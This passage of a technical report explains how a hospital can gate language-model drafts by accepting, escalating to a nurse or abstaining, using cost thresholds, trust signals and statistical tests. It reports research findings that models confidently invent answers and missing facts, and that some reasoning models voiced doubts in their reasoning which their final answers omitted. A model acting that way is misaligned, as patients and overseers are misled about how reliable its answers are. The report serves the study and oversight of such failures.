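In the medicines class, the hospital withholds its least trustworthy drafts rather than sending them to a nurse. At p = 50%, a nurse who misses 30% of errors would let 15 wrong drafts through for every 100 she checked. Sending a draft to her would cost 160 on average, against 100 for withholding it.

The order follows from how fast each action's cost rises with p. The cost of accepting starts at zero and rises with a slope of L. The cost of escalating starts at h and rises more slowly, with a slope of mL, and the cost of abstaining is constant. As p increases, the lowest-cost action can therefore change only to one whose cost rises more slowly. If all three actions are in use, the gate must accept the drafts with the lowest p, escalate the middle ones and abstain on the rest.

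If reviewers catch every error (m = 0), escalating has a fixed cost of h and abstaining has a fixed cost of a. Neither cost depends on p, so the gate only ever uses whichever of the two actions has the lower cost. With h = 10 and a = 100, it accepts when p is below 1%, escalates everything else and never abstains. If a hospital wants to use all three actions in one class, fixed costs for both escalating and abstaining give it no threshold for switching between those two.

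The order changes if not replying becomes more harmful as p rises. This can happen even though an unsent draft cannot hurt anyone, because the same features of a case can make a draft unreliable and a lack of reply dangerous. For example, the model's draft to a patient with a rash and swollen lips may be unreliable because the condition is unusual, and that patient may also be in serious danger if nobody replies.

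Suppose that for urgent messages abstaining costs 100 + 500p instead of a flat 100. At p = 50%, abstaining costs 350 and escalating costs 160. The cost of escalating starts lower and rises more slowly, so the gate never abstains, and every draft with p above 1.4% goes to a nurse. The gate can still abstain at intermediate values of p, but only if abstaining costs very little when the draft is probably right. If abstaining costs 5 + 500p, the gate accepts below 1%, abstains from 1% to 2.5%, and escalates above that. In general, the gate escalates the drafts most likely to be wrong when the cost of abstaining rises with p at a rate greater than mL.

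*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) studies connected cars that receive reports of road hazards from other vehicles and may stay undecided about whether to believe them. Cars that stayed undecided and took no action missed more hazards than cars forced to choose. Waiting helped when further reports arrived and the car then made a decision, which is closer to asking for more information than to abstaining. In dense traffic, where reports were plentiful, inaction did considerably less harm.

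Chow's rule can use a different cost of abstaining for each input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), and the cutoff changes with that cost. The hospital could estimate urgency from the patient's message alone and use that estimate to set *a*, the cost of abstaining, for the draft.

### When the reviewer decides afresh

So far the nurse has checked the model's draft and sometimes missed its errors. She could instead read the patient's message and write her own reply without looking at the draft. If a share r of her replies are wrong, escalating costs h + rL, regardless of p.

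Accepting is now cheaper when pL < h + rL, or

p < r + h / L.

With L = 1000, h = 10 and r = 5%, the gate should accept drafts with up to a 6% chance of being wrong. Even if the nurse's time were free, the threshold would not fall below 5%, because sending her a draft that is less likely to be wrong than she is would add errors. A larger loss does not lower this floor either. If L were 100,000, the threshold would stay just above 5% for a nurse who starts afresh, although it would fall to about 0.014% for a nurse who checks drafts.

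Both alternatives to acceptance now have fixed costs, so the gate will only use whichever costs less. At r = 5%, escalating costs 60 and abstaining costs 100, so the gate never abstains. If r were above 9%, escalating would cost more than 100 and the gate would never escalate.

If the doubtful cases are also hard for the nurse, the nurse's average error rate understates the risk of escalating them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) solves this problem for several experts by comparing each expert's expected loss plus consultation fee for each input. Suppose the nurse costs 10 and errs in 5% of cases like this one, while a pharmacist costs 25 and errs in 2%. If the loss from an error is L = 1000, the nurse's total is 60 and the pharmacist's is 45, so the case should go to the pharmacist. At L = 100, the totals are 15 and 27, so it should go to the nurse.

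The same paper allows the system to buy information for the expert. If looking up the patient's pharmacy record costs 5 and cuts the nurse's error rate to 1%, her total at L = 1000 falls from 60 to 25, which makes her cheaper than the pharmacist working without it. (The figures in this example are invented.)

### Three-way decision theory

Y. Y. Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, developed a general theory of decisions with three outcomes. It grew out of rough set theory, which sorts objects into those definitely in a set, those definitely outside it, and those on the boundary. Yao's theory computes two thresholds from costs. His website, *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, describes them as tolerance for wrong acceptance and wrong rejection.

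The theory considers whether an object belongs to a set X, and offers three actions: accept it as a member, reject it, or defer the decision. Each action has one loss if the object belongs to X and another if it does not. Write λ with two letters, the first for the action (P for accept, B for defer, N for reject) and the second for the truth (P if the object belongs, N if not). If π is the probability that it belongs, the thresholds are

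α = (λPN − λBN) / ((λPN − λBN) + (λBP − λPP))

β = (λBN − λNN) / ((λBN − λNN) + (λNP − λBP)).

The rule accepts when π is at least α, rejects when π is at most β, and defers in between. It requires that α is greater than β and that deferring costs less than the wrong decision but at least as much as the right one.

The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) applies the theory to lending, with applicants in the middle sent to manual review. Suppose that approving a borrower who defaults costs 100, refusing one who would have repaid costs 20, a review costs 5 and a right decision costs nothing. Then α = 95 / 100 and β = 5 / 20. The lender approves applicants with at least a 95% chance of repaying, refuses those with a 25% chance or less, and reviews the rest.

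A lender's refusal is an answer that becomes more likely to be right as π falls, whereas abstaining leaves a patient's question unanswered. The hospital's gate still fits the same formulas if X is the set of correct drafts, so that π = 1 − p, and "reject" means abstain. Accepting costs 0 for a correct draft and L for a wrong one, escalating costs h or h + mL respectively, and abstaining costs a either way. Substituting these gives α = 1 − h / ((1 − m)L) and β = 1 − (a − h) / (mL). For the medicines class, α is 98.6% and β is 70%, which are equivalent to the thresholds of 1.4% and 30% for p. The practical class breaks Yao's conditions because a review costs more than abstaining, so the middle region, where drafts are escalated, disappears.

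Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, extends the approach to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot may execute it, ask about it or refuse. The gate chooses the action with the lowest expected loss according to this matrix:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
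| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%, and refuses when that probability is below 40%. If the instruction can only be clear or ambiguous, the robot never refuses, because asking has a lower loss than refusing in either case. Raising the loss for executing an unsafe instruction makes the robot ask in some cases where it would have executed, but doesn't change when it refuses.

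On a test set of household instructions, the gate's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.83 when Derner asked the models directly what to do. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests that included them. But it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for direct prompting, and needed eleven model responses for each decision instead of one. Derner's losses reflect a preference and do not come from operators of real robots, and nobody ran the plans on a robot.

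### Applying the thresholds outside the model

Models have responded poorly when told how harmful errors are and left to decide when to abstain, so a hospital may still have to calculate the threshold itself. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models penalties for wrong answers that ranged from 1 to 100. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and their error rates stayed flat. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same problem on hard questions, but scores were much better when the researchers applied the optimal threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves.

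DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that models use by default. They told each model how accurate its predictions were likely to be, and found the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. A company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano to save money would change its escalation policy without meaning to.

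Models use stated costs better when they reason more. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, its share of optimal decisions rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning. They also trained a small Qwen model on worked cost calculations, and it made one wrong choice across all the tests in which the prompt stated the expected accuracy. When the prompt omitted that figure, the model invented one, and its score fell to about 84%.

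Derner's newer models, from November 2026, narrow the gap further. A prompt that stated the loss matrix had a loss of 0.57 per household instruction, about twice the gate's. On two other test sets, the gate's loss was significantly lower than that prompt's for only two of the six model configurations. Stating the losses in the prompt may therefore be good enough where errors do little harm and the model reasons well.

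For advice about medicines, an external threshold also lets the hospital inspect and change it. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Palamadai Chandrasekaran, 2026) recommends keeping thresholds outside the model and recording which version applied to each decision. Operators can then make the system more cautious without retraining the model, and a reviewer can later reconstruct why the system accepted a case.

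### Prices or limits for severe harm

All these thresholds need a value for L, and many people would object to setting one for a patient's broken hip. The alternative is to limit how often severe errors may happen and look for the most useful gate within that limit.

Franc and colleagues prove that the best gate accepts cases with an expected loss below some cutoff, whether the designer assigns a cost to rejections or sets a maximum selective risk and seeks the highest coverage. Cases exactly at the cutoff may need a random choice. The two approaches differ in how the designer finds the cutoff. Franc and colleagues note that a risk limit is useful when errors and rejections have costs in different units, such as injuries and staff hours.

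Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, combine prices and limits in one framework for systems built on language models. The name stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. They divide failures into those with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, and those that people can only rank by severity, such as a serious clinical error. The system's score is

RADE = U − λC,

where U is the value of correctly completed requests, C is the cost of computing, retries, reviews and priced failures, and λ converts costs into units of value. Severe failures do not appear in the score. Each has a maximum probability per request, and a system that exceeds any maximum is out of the running, however high its score.

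The score is value minus cost, because a ratio of value to cost would favour systems that do very little. Abbas and colleagues compare a system that completes 20% of requests at 1 cent each with one that completes 90% at 10 cents each, where a correct answer is worth a dollar. The first system has the higher ratio (20 versus 9), even though the second produces more net value per request (80 cents versus 19 cents).

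The argument for limits is that pricing can raise the acceptance threshold for reasons unrelated to patients' safety. If a shortage of nurses raises the cost of a review from 10 to 50, the threshold for advice about medicines rises from 1.4% to 7.1%. The hospital then releases riskier advice because its staff are busy, even though errors are no less harmful than before. A limit would force the hospital to withhold more drafts or hire more nurses instead.

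Prices can also be manipulated, because the organisation that runs the gate benefits from a low L and may count only refunds, fines and lawsuits. Abbas and colleagues say that L should include the damage to everyone affected. If a harm falls on people who did not accept the risk, or if its price would be based only on assumptions, they treat it as severe and set a limit on it.

The argument for assigning a cost to errors is that any limit on errors implies one anyway. Suppose the hospital handles 1,000 messages about medicines. The draft has a 0.5% chance of being wrong for 800 of them, 5% for 150 and 40% for 50. At the costs used earlier, the gate accepts the 800, escalates the 150 and abstains on the 50. About four errors reach patients through accepted drafts and 2.25 through reviewed ones, which together amount to 0.625% of messages.

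If the hospital adds a limit of 0.5%, it must prevent another 1.25 errors. The cheapest way is to review some of the 800 good drafts. Each review costs 10 and prevents 0.0035 errors on average, so the hospital needs about 357 more reviews, which more than triples the review load. That comes to nearly 2,900 per error prevented, but the hospital had set the loss from an error at 1,000. It needed both figures to see that either the limit is too strict or it set the loss too low.

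Limits have two other weaknesses. A limit on an average can let through individual cases that pricing would stop. If nine drafts each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and a tenth has a 5.5% chance, the average is 1%, and a gate with a 1% limit on selective risk may accept them all. Escalating the tenth draft would have cut its expected cost from 55 to 26.5. A limit also provides no incentive to reduce errors further once a system has met it. In RADE, a system with severe errors in 0.49% of requests beats one with 0.1% if both are within the limit and the first is a cent cheaper.

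If the loss assigned to unsafe execution is high enough, a separate cap on risk may be redundant. Derner tested a version of the robot gate that also forbade execution whenever the estimated probability of danger exceeded a fixed cap. Average loss on the test sets changed by at most 0.004 per instruction, and neither version executed an unsafe instruction. With a loss of 20 for unsafe execution, the gate was already so cautious that the cap made little difference. The experiment doesn't show how much a cap would help if an operator had set the loss too low, which is when it would be most useful.

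For the strictest class, the hospital should set a limit on errors and also put a price on errors within that limit. The limit protects patients if the price is too low or staff time becomes scarce, and the price still gives a reason to avoid errors once the gate has met the limit. RADE permits both for harms that have a defensible price. For other harms, the hospital could at least calculate the figure its limit implies, as in the example of the 357 reviews, and ask whether it would defend that figure in public.

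The limit must also cover harm from withheld answers, since a gate can reduce released errors to zero by releasing nothing. RADE discourages this by giving no credit for unanswered requests. But if a withheld answer leaves an allergic reaction untreated, that counts as a severe failure only if the hospital lists it as one.

Abbas and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the limits, the prices and the line between them are value judgments. They argue that the operator should make those judgments together with regulators, independent auditors or the people at risk, and should publish the figures with reasons. They also want each limit to hold for every affected group, because an overall rate can hide a much higher rate in one group, just as it can hide fraud among exempted payments.

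## Estimating how far an output can be trusted

Every threshold so far depends on p, the probability that an output is wrong. Nobody can observe p for a single draft, so a gate estimates it from a signal, such as the model's stated confidence or the agreement among several drafts of the same reply. Some signals take more computation than others, and each misses some kinds of error. Errors matter most when the signal indicates that the output is reliable, because the gate then releases it without review.

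### Ranking and calibration

A trust estimate can rank outputs well without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible, as Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. Suppose that seven of ten drafts are correct and the hospital tries two estimates:

| | Score of the seven correct drafts | Score of the three wrong drafts | Calibrated? | Ranking |
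|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes, since 70% are correct | None |
| Estimate B | 0.40 | 0.30 | No | Perfect |

Estimate A is useless for gating because any cutoff accepts either all ten drafts or none. Estimate B separates the drafts perfectly at a cutoff of 0.35, but a manager who took its values literally and required 0.95 would release nothing.

B is much easier to fix than A. Once the hospital has checked enough drafts to learn that those scored 0.40 are correct and those scored 0.30 are wrong, it can replace B's scores with accurate ones. This correction can't help A, because A gives correct and wrong drafts the same score.

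Researchers often measure ranking by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital's original table of ten drafts has an AUROC of 0.71, because the correct draft scores higher in 15 of the 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong draft. The dizziness draft, a confident error, accounts for all six failures, and without it the AUROC would be 1. In a larger set, a few such errors would hardly change the AUROC, but a strict gate would still release them.

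### Token probabilities

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. A gate can average the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole output. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, but the gate needs access to them.

Averaging can hide the model's uncertainty about a critical word. Suppose a reply has 40 tokens, and the model gave 39 of them a probability of 0.99 each but gave the dose only 0.5. The average log-probability, converted back to a probability, is 0.97. The reply scores as high as the dizziness draft did, even though the model was very unsure of the dose.

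In longer replies, a correct statement can have a low probability because the model could have worded it in many other ways. This is less of a problem when the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no". Even then, the probability reflects how strongly the model favours the answer, so a mistake that it has learned thoroughly still gets a high probability.

### Stated confidence

A gate can also prompt the model for a confidence score. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model, but some models give nearly the same score every time.

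*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well AI agents answer questions from evidence. In a version that buried the evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or above out of 100. Those 118 ratings averaged 98.4, but only 81.4% of the answers were correct. Low ratings were informative but rare, as four of the other five answers were wrong. A gate with a cutoff of 90 would have withheld those five answers and released about 22 wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more, and were close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

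*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models' stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, although it was consistently underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, with probabilities bunched near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Two models beat the human tester, but the question set was small. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped. Newer models were not always better calibrated, so a hospital can't assume that an upgrade will make the stated probabilities more reliable.

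### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model is guessing, it may give a different answer each time. A gate can exploit this by generating several answers to the same question and measuring how much they disagree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning rather than wording. It groups answers that imply each other, then calculates

H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

Suppose the hospital asks a model ten times how much of a medicine a patient should take. Six answers mean 10 mg a day, including one worded as "two 5 mg tablets". Three mean 5 mg, and one is advice to ask a pharmacist. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90. The entropy of ten answers can range from 0, if they all mean the same thing, to 2.30, if they all mean different things.

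Semantic entropy requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing them, but it can be much better than token probabilities at identifying wrong answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on three models and three sets of factual questions. When a gate withheld the answers that scored worst, 59% of them were wrong if it used token probabilities, compared with 85% if it used semantic entropy.

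Semantic entropy still misses errors that the model repeats. If the model reads 5 mg from the dizzy patient's outdated record every time, all ten drafts give that dose and the entropy is 0.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such errors in four small models, using general-knowledge and medical questions. It compared semantic entropy with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state to predict whether its answer will be correct. On general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy ranked answers better for Llama 3.2 3B (an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.81 for the probe), while the probe was better for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84). Many of Qwen's answers, both correct and incorrect, had an entropy of nearly 0, but the probe often gave the incorrect ones a higher risk score.

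The difference matters most for strict gates. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy cutoff brought the error rate down to 15% without rejecting almost everything. Adding the probe lowered the error rate the gate could reach. The combination usually helped on the other questions too, but it did not reliably improve on semantic entropy for the hardest medical set, where the models were often wrong and the probe was harder to calibrate. The study covered only short answers and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may fail differently.

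### Verifiers and retrieved documents

A verifier is a separate model or program that checks the finished output. It adds at least one call per draft, and how much its verdict changes p depends on the verifier's error rates.

Suppose 5% of the hospital's drafts about medicines are wrong, and a verifier rejects 80% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the correct ones. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 drafts, it passes 10 wrong ones and 855 correct ones, so a draft that passes has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. It rejects 40 wrong drafts and 95 correct ones, so a rejected draft has a 29.6% chance of being wrong. Under the earlier thresholds for medicines, 1.4% and 30%, the gate would accept the drafts that pass and escalate the rest.

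The hospital has to measure those error rates on its own messages. Even simple checks make errors. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model to judge whether other models had declined to answer, and the Llama model's verdicts were 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample. A verifier also misses errors that it shares with the drafting model. If both learned the same outdated dosing advice, the verifier will approve the drafting model's mistake.

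A gate can instead retrieve documents and check whether they support each claim in the draft. This requires a search, a comparison for each claim and an up-to-date collection of documents. It can catch invented facts that a model repeats consistently, which sampling would miss. But the check is only as reliable as the documents. The medication list, for example, would support the dizziness draft, so the gate still needs a contradiction check.

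### A learned predictor of correctness

A hospital could collect past outputs, label each as correct or wrong, and train a small model to predict correctness from several signals instead of choosing one. Labelling the outputs would take the most work. The model may also fail on kinds of error missing from its training data.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built such a predictor for content moderation. A language model decides whether a post breaks a rule, or reports that the evidence or the rule is unclear. The predictor combines token probabilities, stated confidence and those two reports into a probability that the decision is correct. If the probability falls below a cutoff, the case goes to a person. The reports also help determine where to send it, since senior reviewers can judge unclear evidence, while an unclear rule needs rewriting.

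The researchers, most of whom work for the moderation vendor Zefr, tested the predictor on texts and videos. For GPT-4o-mini's decisions on about 900 text cases, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal, and it cut the number of cases sent to reviewers from 331 to 148. For most models, removing the token probabilities worsened results the most. Removing stated confidence typically raised costs by 5–15%. Results on the videos were mixed, and for some Qwen and Llama models the predictor saved nothing compared with a single signal.

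The reported cost savings are too large. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, and report that the predictor reduced the total cost for GPT-4o-mini's text decisions from $132 to $38. Without review, the test's 150 errors would have cost $127, or about 85 cents each. A review therefore costs about 54 cents, and 148 reviews cost $80, already more than the reported total. The cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it assigns the error no cost and then also subtracts what it would have cost.

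Counting each saving once gives a different picture:

| Gate for GPT-4o-mini, text cases | Reviews | Errors caught, out of 150 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | about 103 | about $219 |
| Learned predictor | 148 | about 100 | about $122 |

The predictor catches nearly as many errors as the single signal with fewer than half the reviews, but it barely saves money compared with having no gate. On the videos, the same calculation gives about $56 with the predictor and $42 without a gate.

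The reason is that reviews are expensive, which puts the threshold for perfect reviewers, h / L, at 64%. About two thirds of the text cases the predictor escalated were wrong, so escalating them just broke even. In the hospital's medicines class, a review costs only 1% as much as an error, so the same predictor could save a great deal.

### Whether the question can be answered

A score that predicts whether an answer is correct may not show that the question has no answer. For example, a patient might ask when to book the second dose of a vaccine that needs only one. Any date would be wrong, but the model may confidently give a date because the question looks routine.

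*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each model attempted both answerable and unanswerable questions. Wagner then trained simple classifiers on either the answer's token probabilities or the model's internal state. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Source of the signal | Separating correct from wrong answers | Separating answerable from unanswerable questions |
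|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The near-perfect figures for internal state overstate how much information the models hold about whether a question is answerable. The unanswerable questions came from different sources than the answerable ones and used different vocabulary, and a classifier given only the words in the question reached 0.87.

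Wagner therefore ran a second test with real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rested on a false assumption. The words alone scored 0.59, token probabilities 0.50–0.58, and classifiers trained on internal state 0.69–0.73. Asking the models afterwards whether their answers were true scored only 0.54–0.58. The internal signal is real but moderate, and ordinary confidence scores are nearly useless for this purpose.

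With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never challenged a false assumption. When Wagner told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the questions that contained them, but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner used the internal signal to decide which questions should get the instruction, those rates fell to 42% and 14%. If sound and unsound questions were equally common, the share of justified challenges would rise from 56% to 75%. Some of the corrections were still wrong.

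A gate can use the two scores separately by accepting an output only if the question looks answerable and the answer looks correct. Wagner's limits allowed the gate to answer up to 15% of unanswerable questions and to release up to 50% of wrong answers to answerable ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gate with two cutoffs kept 12 of 16 correct answers, while a single cutoff on confidence kept 5 and merging the two scores into one kept 13. Separate cutoffs therefore don't always keep the most correct answers, but they let the hospital set and report a limit for each kind of failure. The samples were tiny and a 50% limit would be far too loose for medical advice, so the experiment supports the design but not any particular cutoff.

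### Self-questioning before an answer

The signals so far mostly judge an answer or the model's state while producing one. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) describes a method that asks the model to examine what it knows before answering. The model lists each piece of information it needs, rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. The method needs no training or access to the model's internals, but takes three calls instead of one.

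Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. With a threshold of 0.90, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and selective risk was 10.3%. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, with a decrease for every model.

The method also withheld many correct answers. On average, each model declined about 100 questions, 69% of which it would have answered correctly with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Each abstention therefore prevented about 0.31 errors, so the method is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as an abstention, before counting the extra calls. The values invented for the hospital meet this condition, since they treat an error as ten times as bad as an abstention in both classes.

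A threshold of 0.90 does not guarantee that 90% of accepted answers will be correct. On a second test with short written answers, the same threshold produced a selective risk of 33%, even though five models declined 17% of the questions. The scores were also bunched together. On the first test, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced coverage by less than one percentage point.

It is unclear how much the method would help the strongest models. On the multiple-choice test, the small model Mistral 7B scored as well as GPT-5.5 without self-questioning, so the test does little to separate weak models from strong ones.

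### Why models guess

Part of the difficulty comes from how developers train and score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides the explanation into two stages. In the first, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that saw one only once has little to learn from. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

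Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

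They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the same guess would score an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. As under the earlier cost rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same argument. Kalai and colleagues call tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations. They want developers to add stated penalties to well-known benchmarks because specialised hallucination tests rarely influence the main rankings.

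Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing. OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors work, also rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. Its *Why language models hallucinate* argues that some questions will always be unanswerable, but a model can abstain from answering them.

*AbstentionBench* provides evidence that training for correct answers can make models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models answerable questions and more than 35,000 with no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unknown weight at 5 mg per kilogram. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics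 and science. The two reasoning models often invented the missing information.

Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem can be solved, but that the models often fail to abstain when it can't. A gate that checks only the final answer would miss this information. But in *AbstentionBench*, checking the reasoning as well led to more false alarms. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

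Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best current ones do much better on at least one test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of difficult factual questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points, so the scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed easy questions, which lowered most models' scores.

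Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, gets about 12% wrong, and gives no answer or a partial one to the remaining 9%. Wrong answers therefore make up about 57% of the responses that aren't correct, a share Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on the test, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next with 8%, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The rate also leaves out correct answers, so a hospital can't use it as an estimate of selective risk.

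### Training a model to abstain or gating it from outside

Developers can train a model to abstain by rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and giving "I don't know" a reward in between. Or they can let the model answer every question and use an external gate to decide which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026. They adjusted the gate so that it let through answers to the same share of questions as the trained model answered, since a model can look more accurate by answering fewer questions.

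A trained model can make fewer errors at the same coverage because it chooses better which answers to withhold or because it gives better answers. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and a gate withholds 20 answers, 84% of which are wrong. This removes about 17 errors and leaves about 13 among the 80 accepted answers, a selective risk of 16.5%. If training turned a net four wrong answers into correct ones, the risk would fall to 11.5%, even if the decisions about what to withhold were no better.

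Zhang and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern with TruthRL, a leading method for training models to abstain. The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained, and 84.6% of those on which an external gate using semantic entropy abstained. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about five percentage points on average.

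The researchers then trained the same models only to answer correctly and added a gate after them. With a probe as its signal, this combination had an average selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and won 17 of 27 comparisons. It beat two other abstention-training methods by 8.1 and 9.4 points. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions, so the result may not carry over to frontier models or long medical replies. It still means that a developer who reports fewer errors after abstention training should show how much of the improvement comes from abstaining.

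Abstention training is also harder to adjust than an external cutoff. Zhang and colleagues tried to make TruthRL more or less cautious by retraining it with three different rewards for abstaining, but in eight of nine settings coverage varied by less than five percentage points. This complicates Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because better incentives may encourage abstention without giving an operator precise control over how often the model abstains.

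Luo and colleagues compromise by training the model's stated confidence but leaving the cutoff out of training. Their method rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with the largest rewards and penalties for the model's most confident answers. This teaches the model to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The method achieved a better trade-off between risk and coverage than training for accuracy or calibration.

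A hospital that relies on an external gate must still recheck it whenever the model changes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training for accuracy often weakened signals from the model itself, including token probabilities and semantic entropy. The probe held up much better, but only because the researchers refitted it to each new version.

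## Testing thresholds for each risk class

Rechecking a gate means testing the cutoff for each risk class separately. The test starts from a target that the hospital derives from its costs and limits, such as a selective risk of at most 2%. The cutoff should meet this target on future messages as well as on those clinicians have already checked.

### Why a cutoff that looks safe can fail

The simplest method is to have clinicians check a sample of drafts, then choose the most permissive cutoff whose error rate in the sample is within the target. One problem is that an unsafe cutoff can meet the target by chance. Suppose the target is 1%, but 2% of the drafts above a cutoff are wrong. A sample of 100 accepted drafts has a 40% chance of containing at most one error, which would make the cutoff look safe.

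Comparing several cutoffs increases the risk of approving an unsafe one. If the hospital tried five cutoffs, each with a true error rate of 2%, on separate samples of 100 drafts, the chance that at least one would look safe is 92%. Testing them all on the same drafts lowers that chance because the results overlap, but it stays above 40%. The most permissive cutoff that passes also tends to be close to the error limit, where a slightly lucky sample can hide a true error rate above the limit.

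*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, October 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used fast models that return a score instead of text, on tasks such as blocking harmful prompts and discarding irrelevant documents. The software had to act on every item because there was nobody to escalate to. An error meant allowing a harmful item or discarding a relevant document. The study covered 282 settings, combining 47 model-dataset pairs with six targets from 5% to 50%.

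| How the cutoff was chosen | Settings with a measurable error rate | Share above the target | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the score as a true probability | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points | 73.3 points |
| Most permissive cutoff that looked safe | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

Treating the score as a probability produced the worst single result. The target was 5%, but 78% of the prompts that one model allowed on one dataset were harmful. Choosing a cutoff that looked safe missed the target more often, but by a smaller margin.

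Learn Then Test, a statistical method explained below, did much better partly because it often approved no cutoff. This happened in 129 of the 282 settings, and at the 5% target it approved a cutoff for only 10 of the 47 pairings. Better scores make approval easier. When Messoudi and Mansar trained a small model on about 10,000 examples, the number of settings with an approved cutoff rose from 13 to 31 out of 36.

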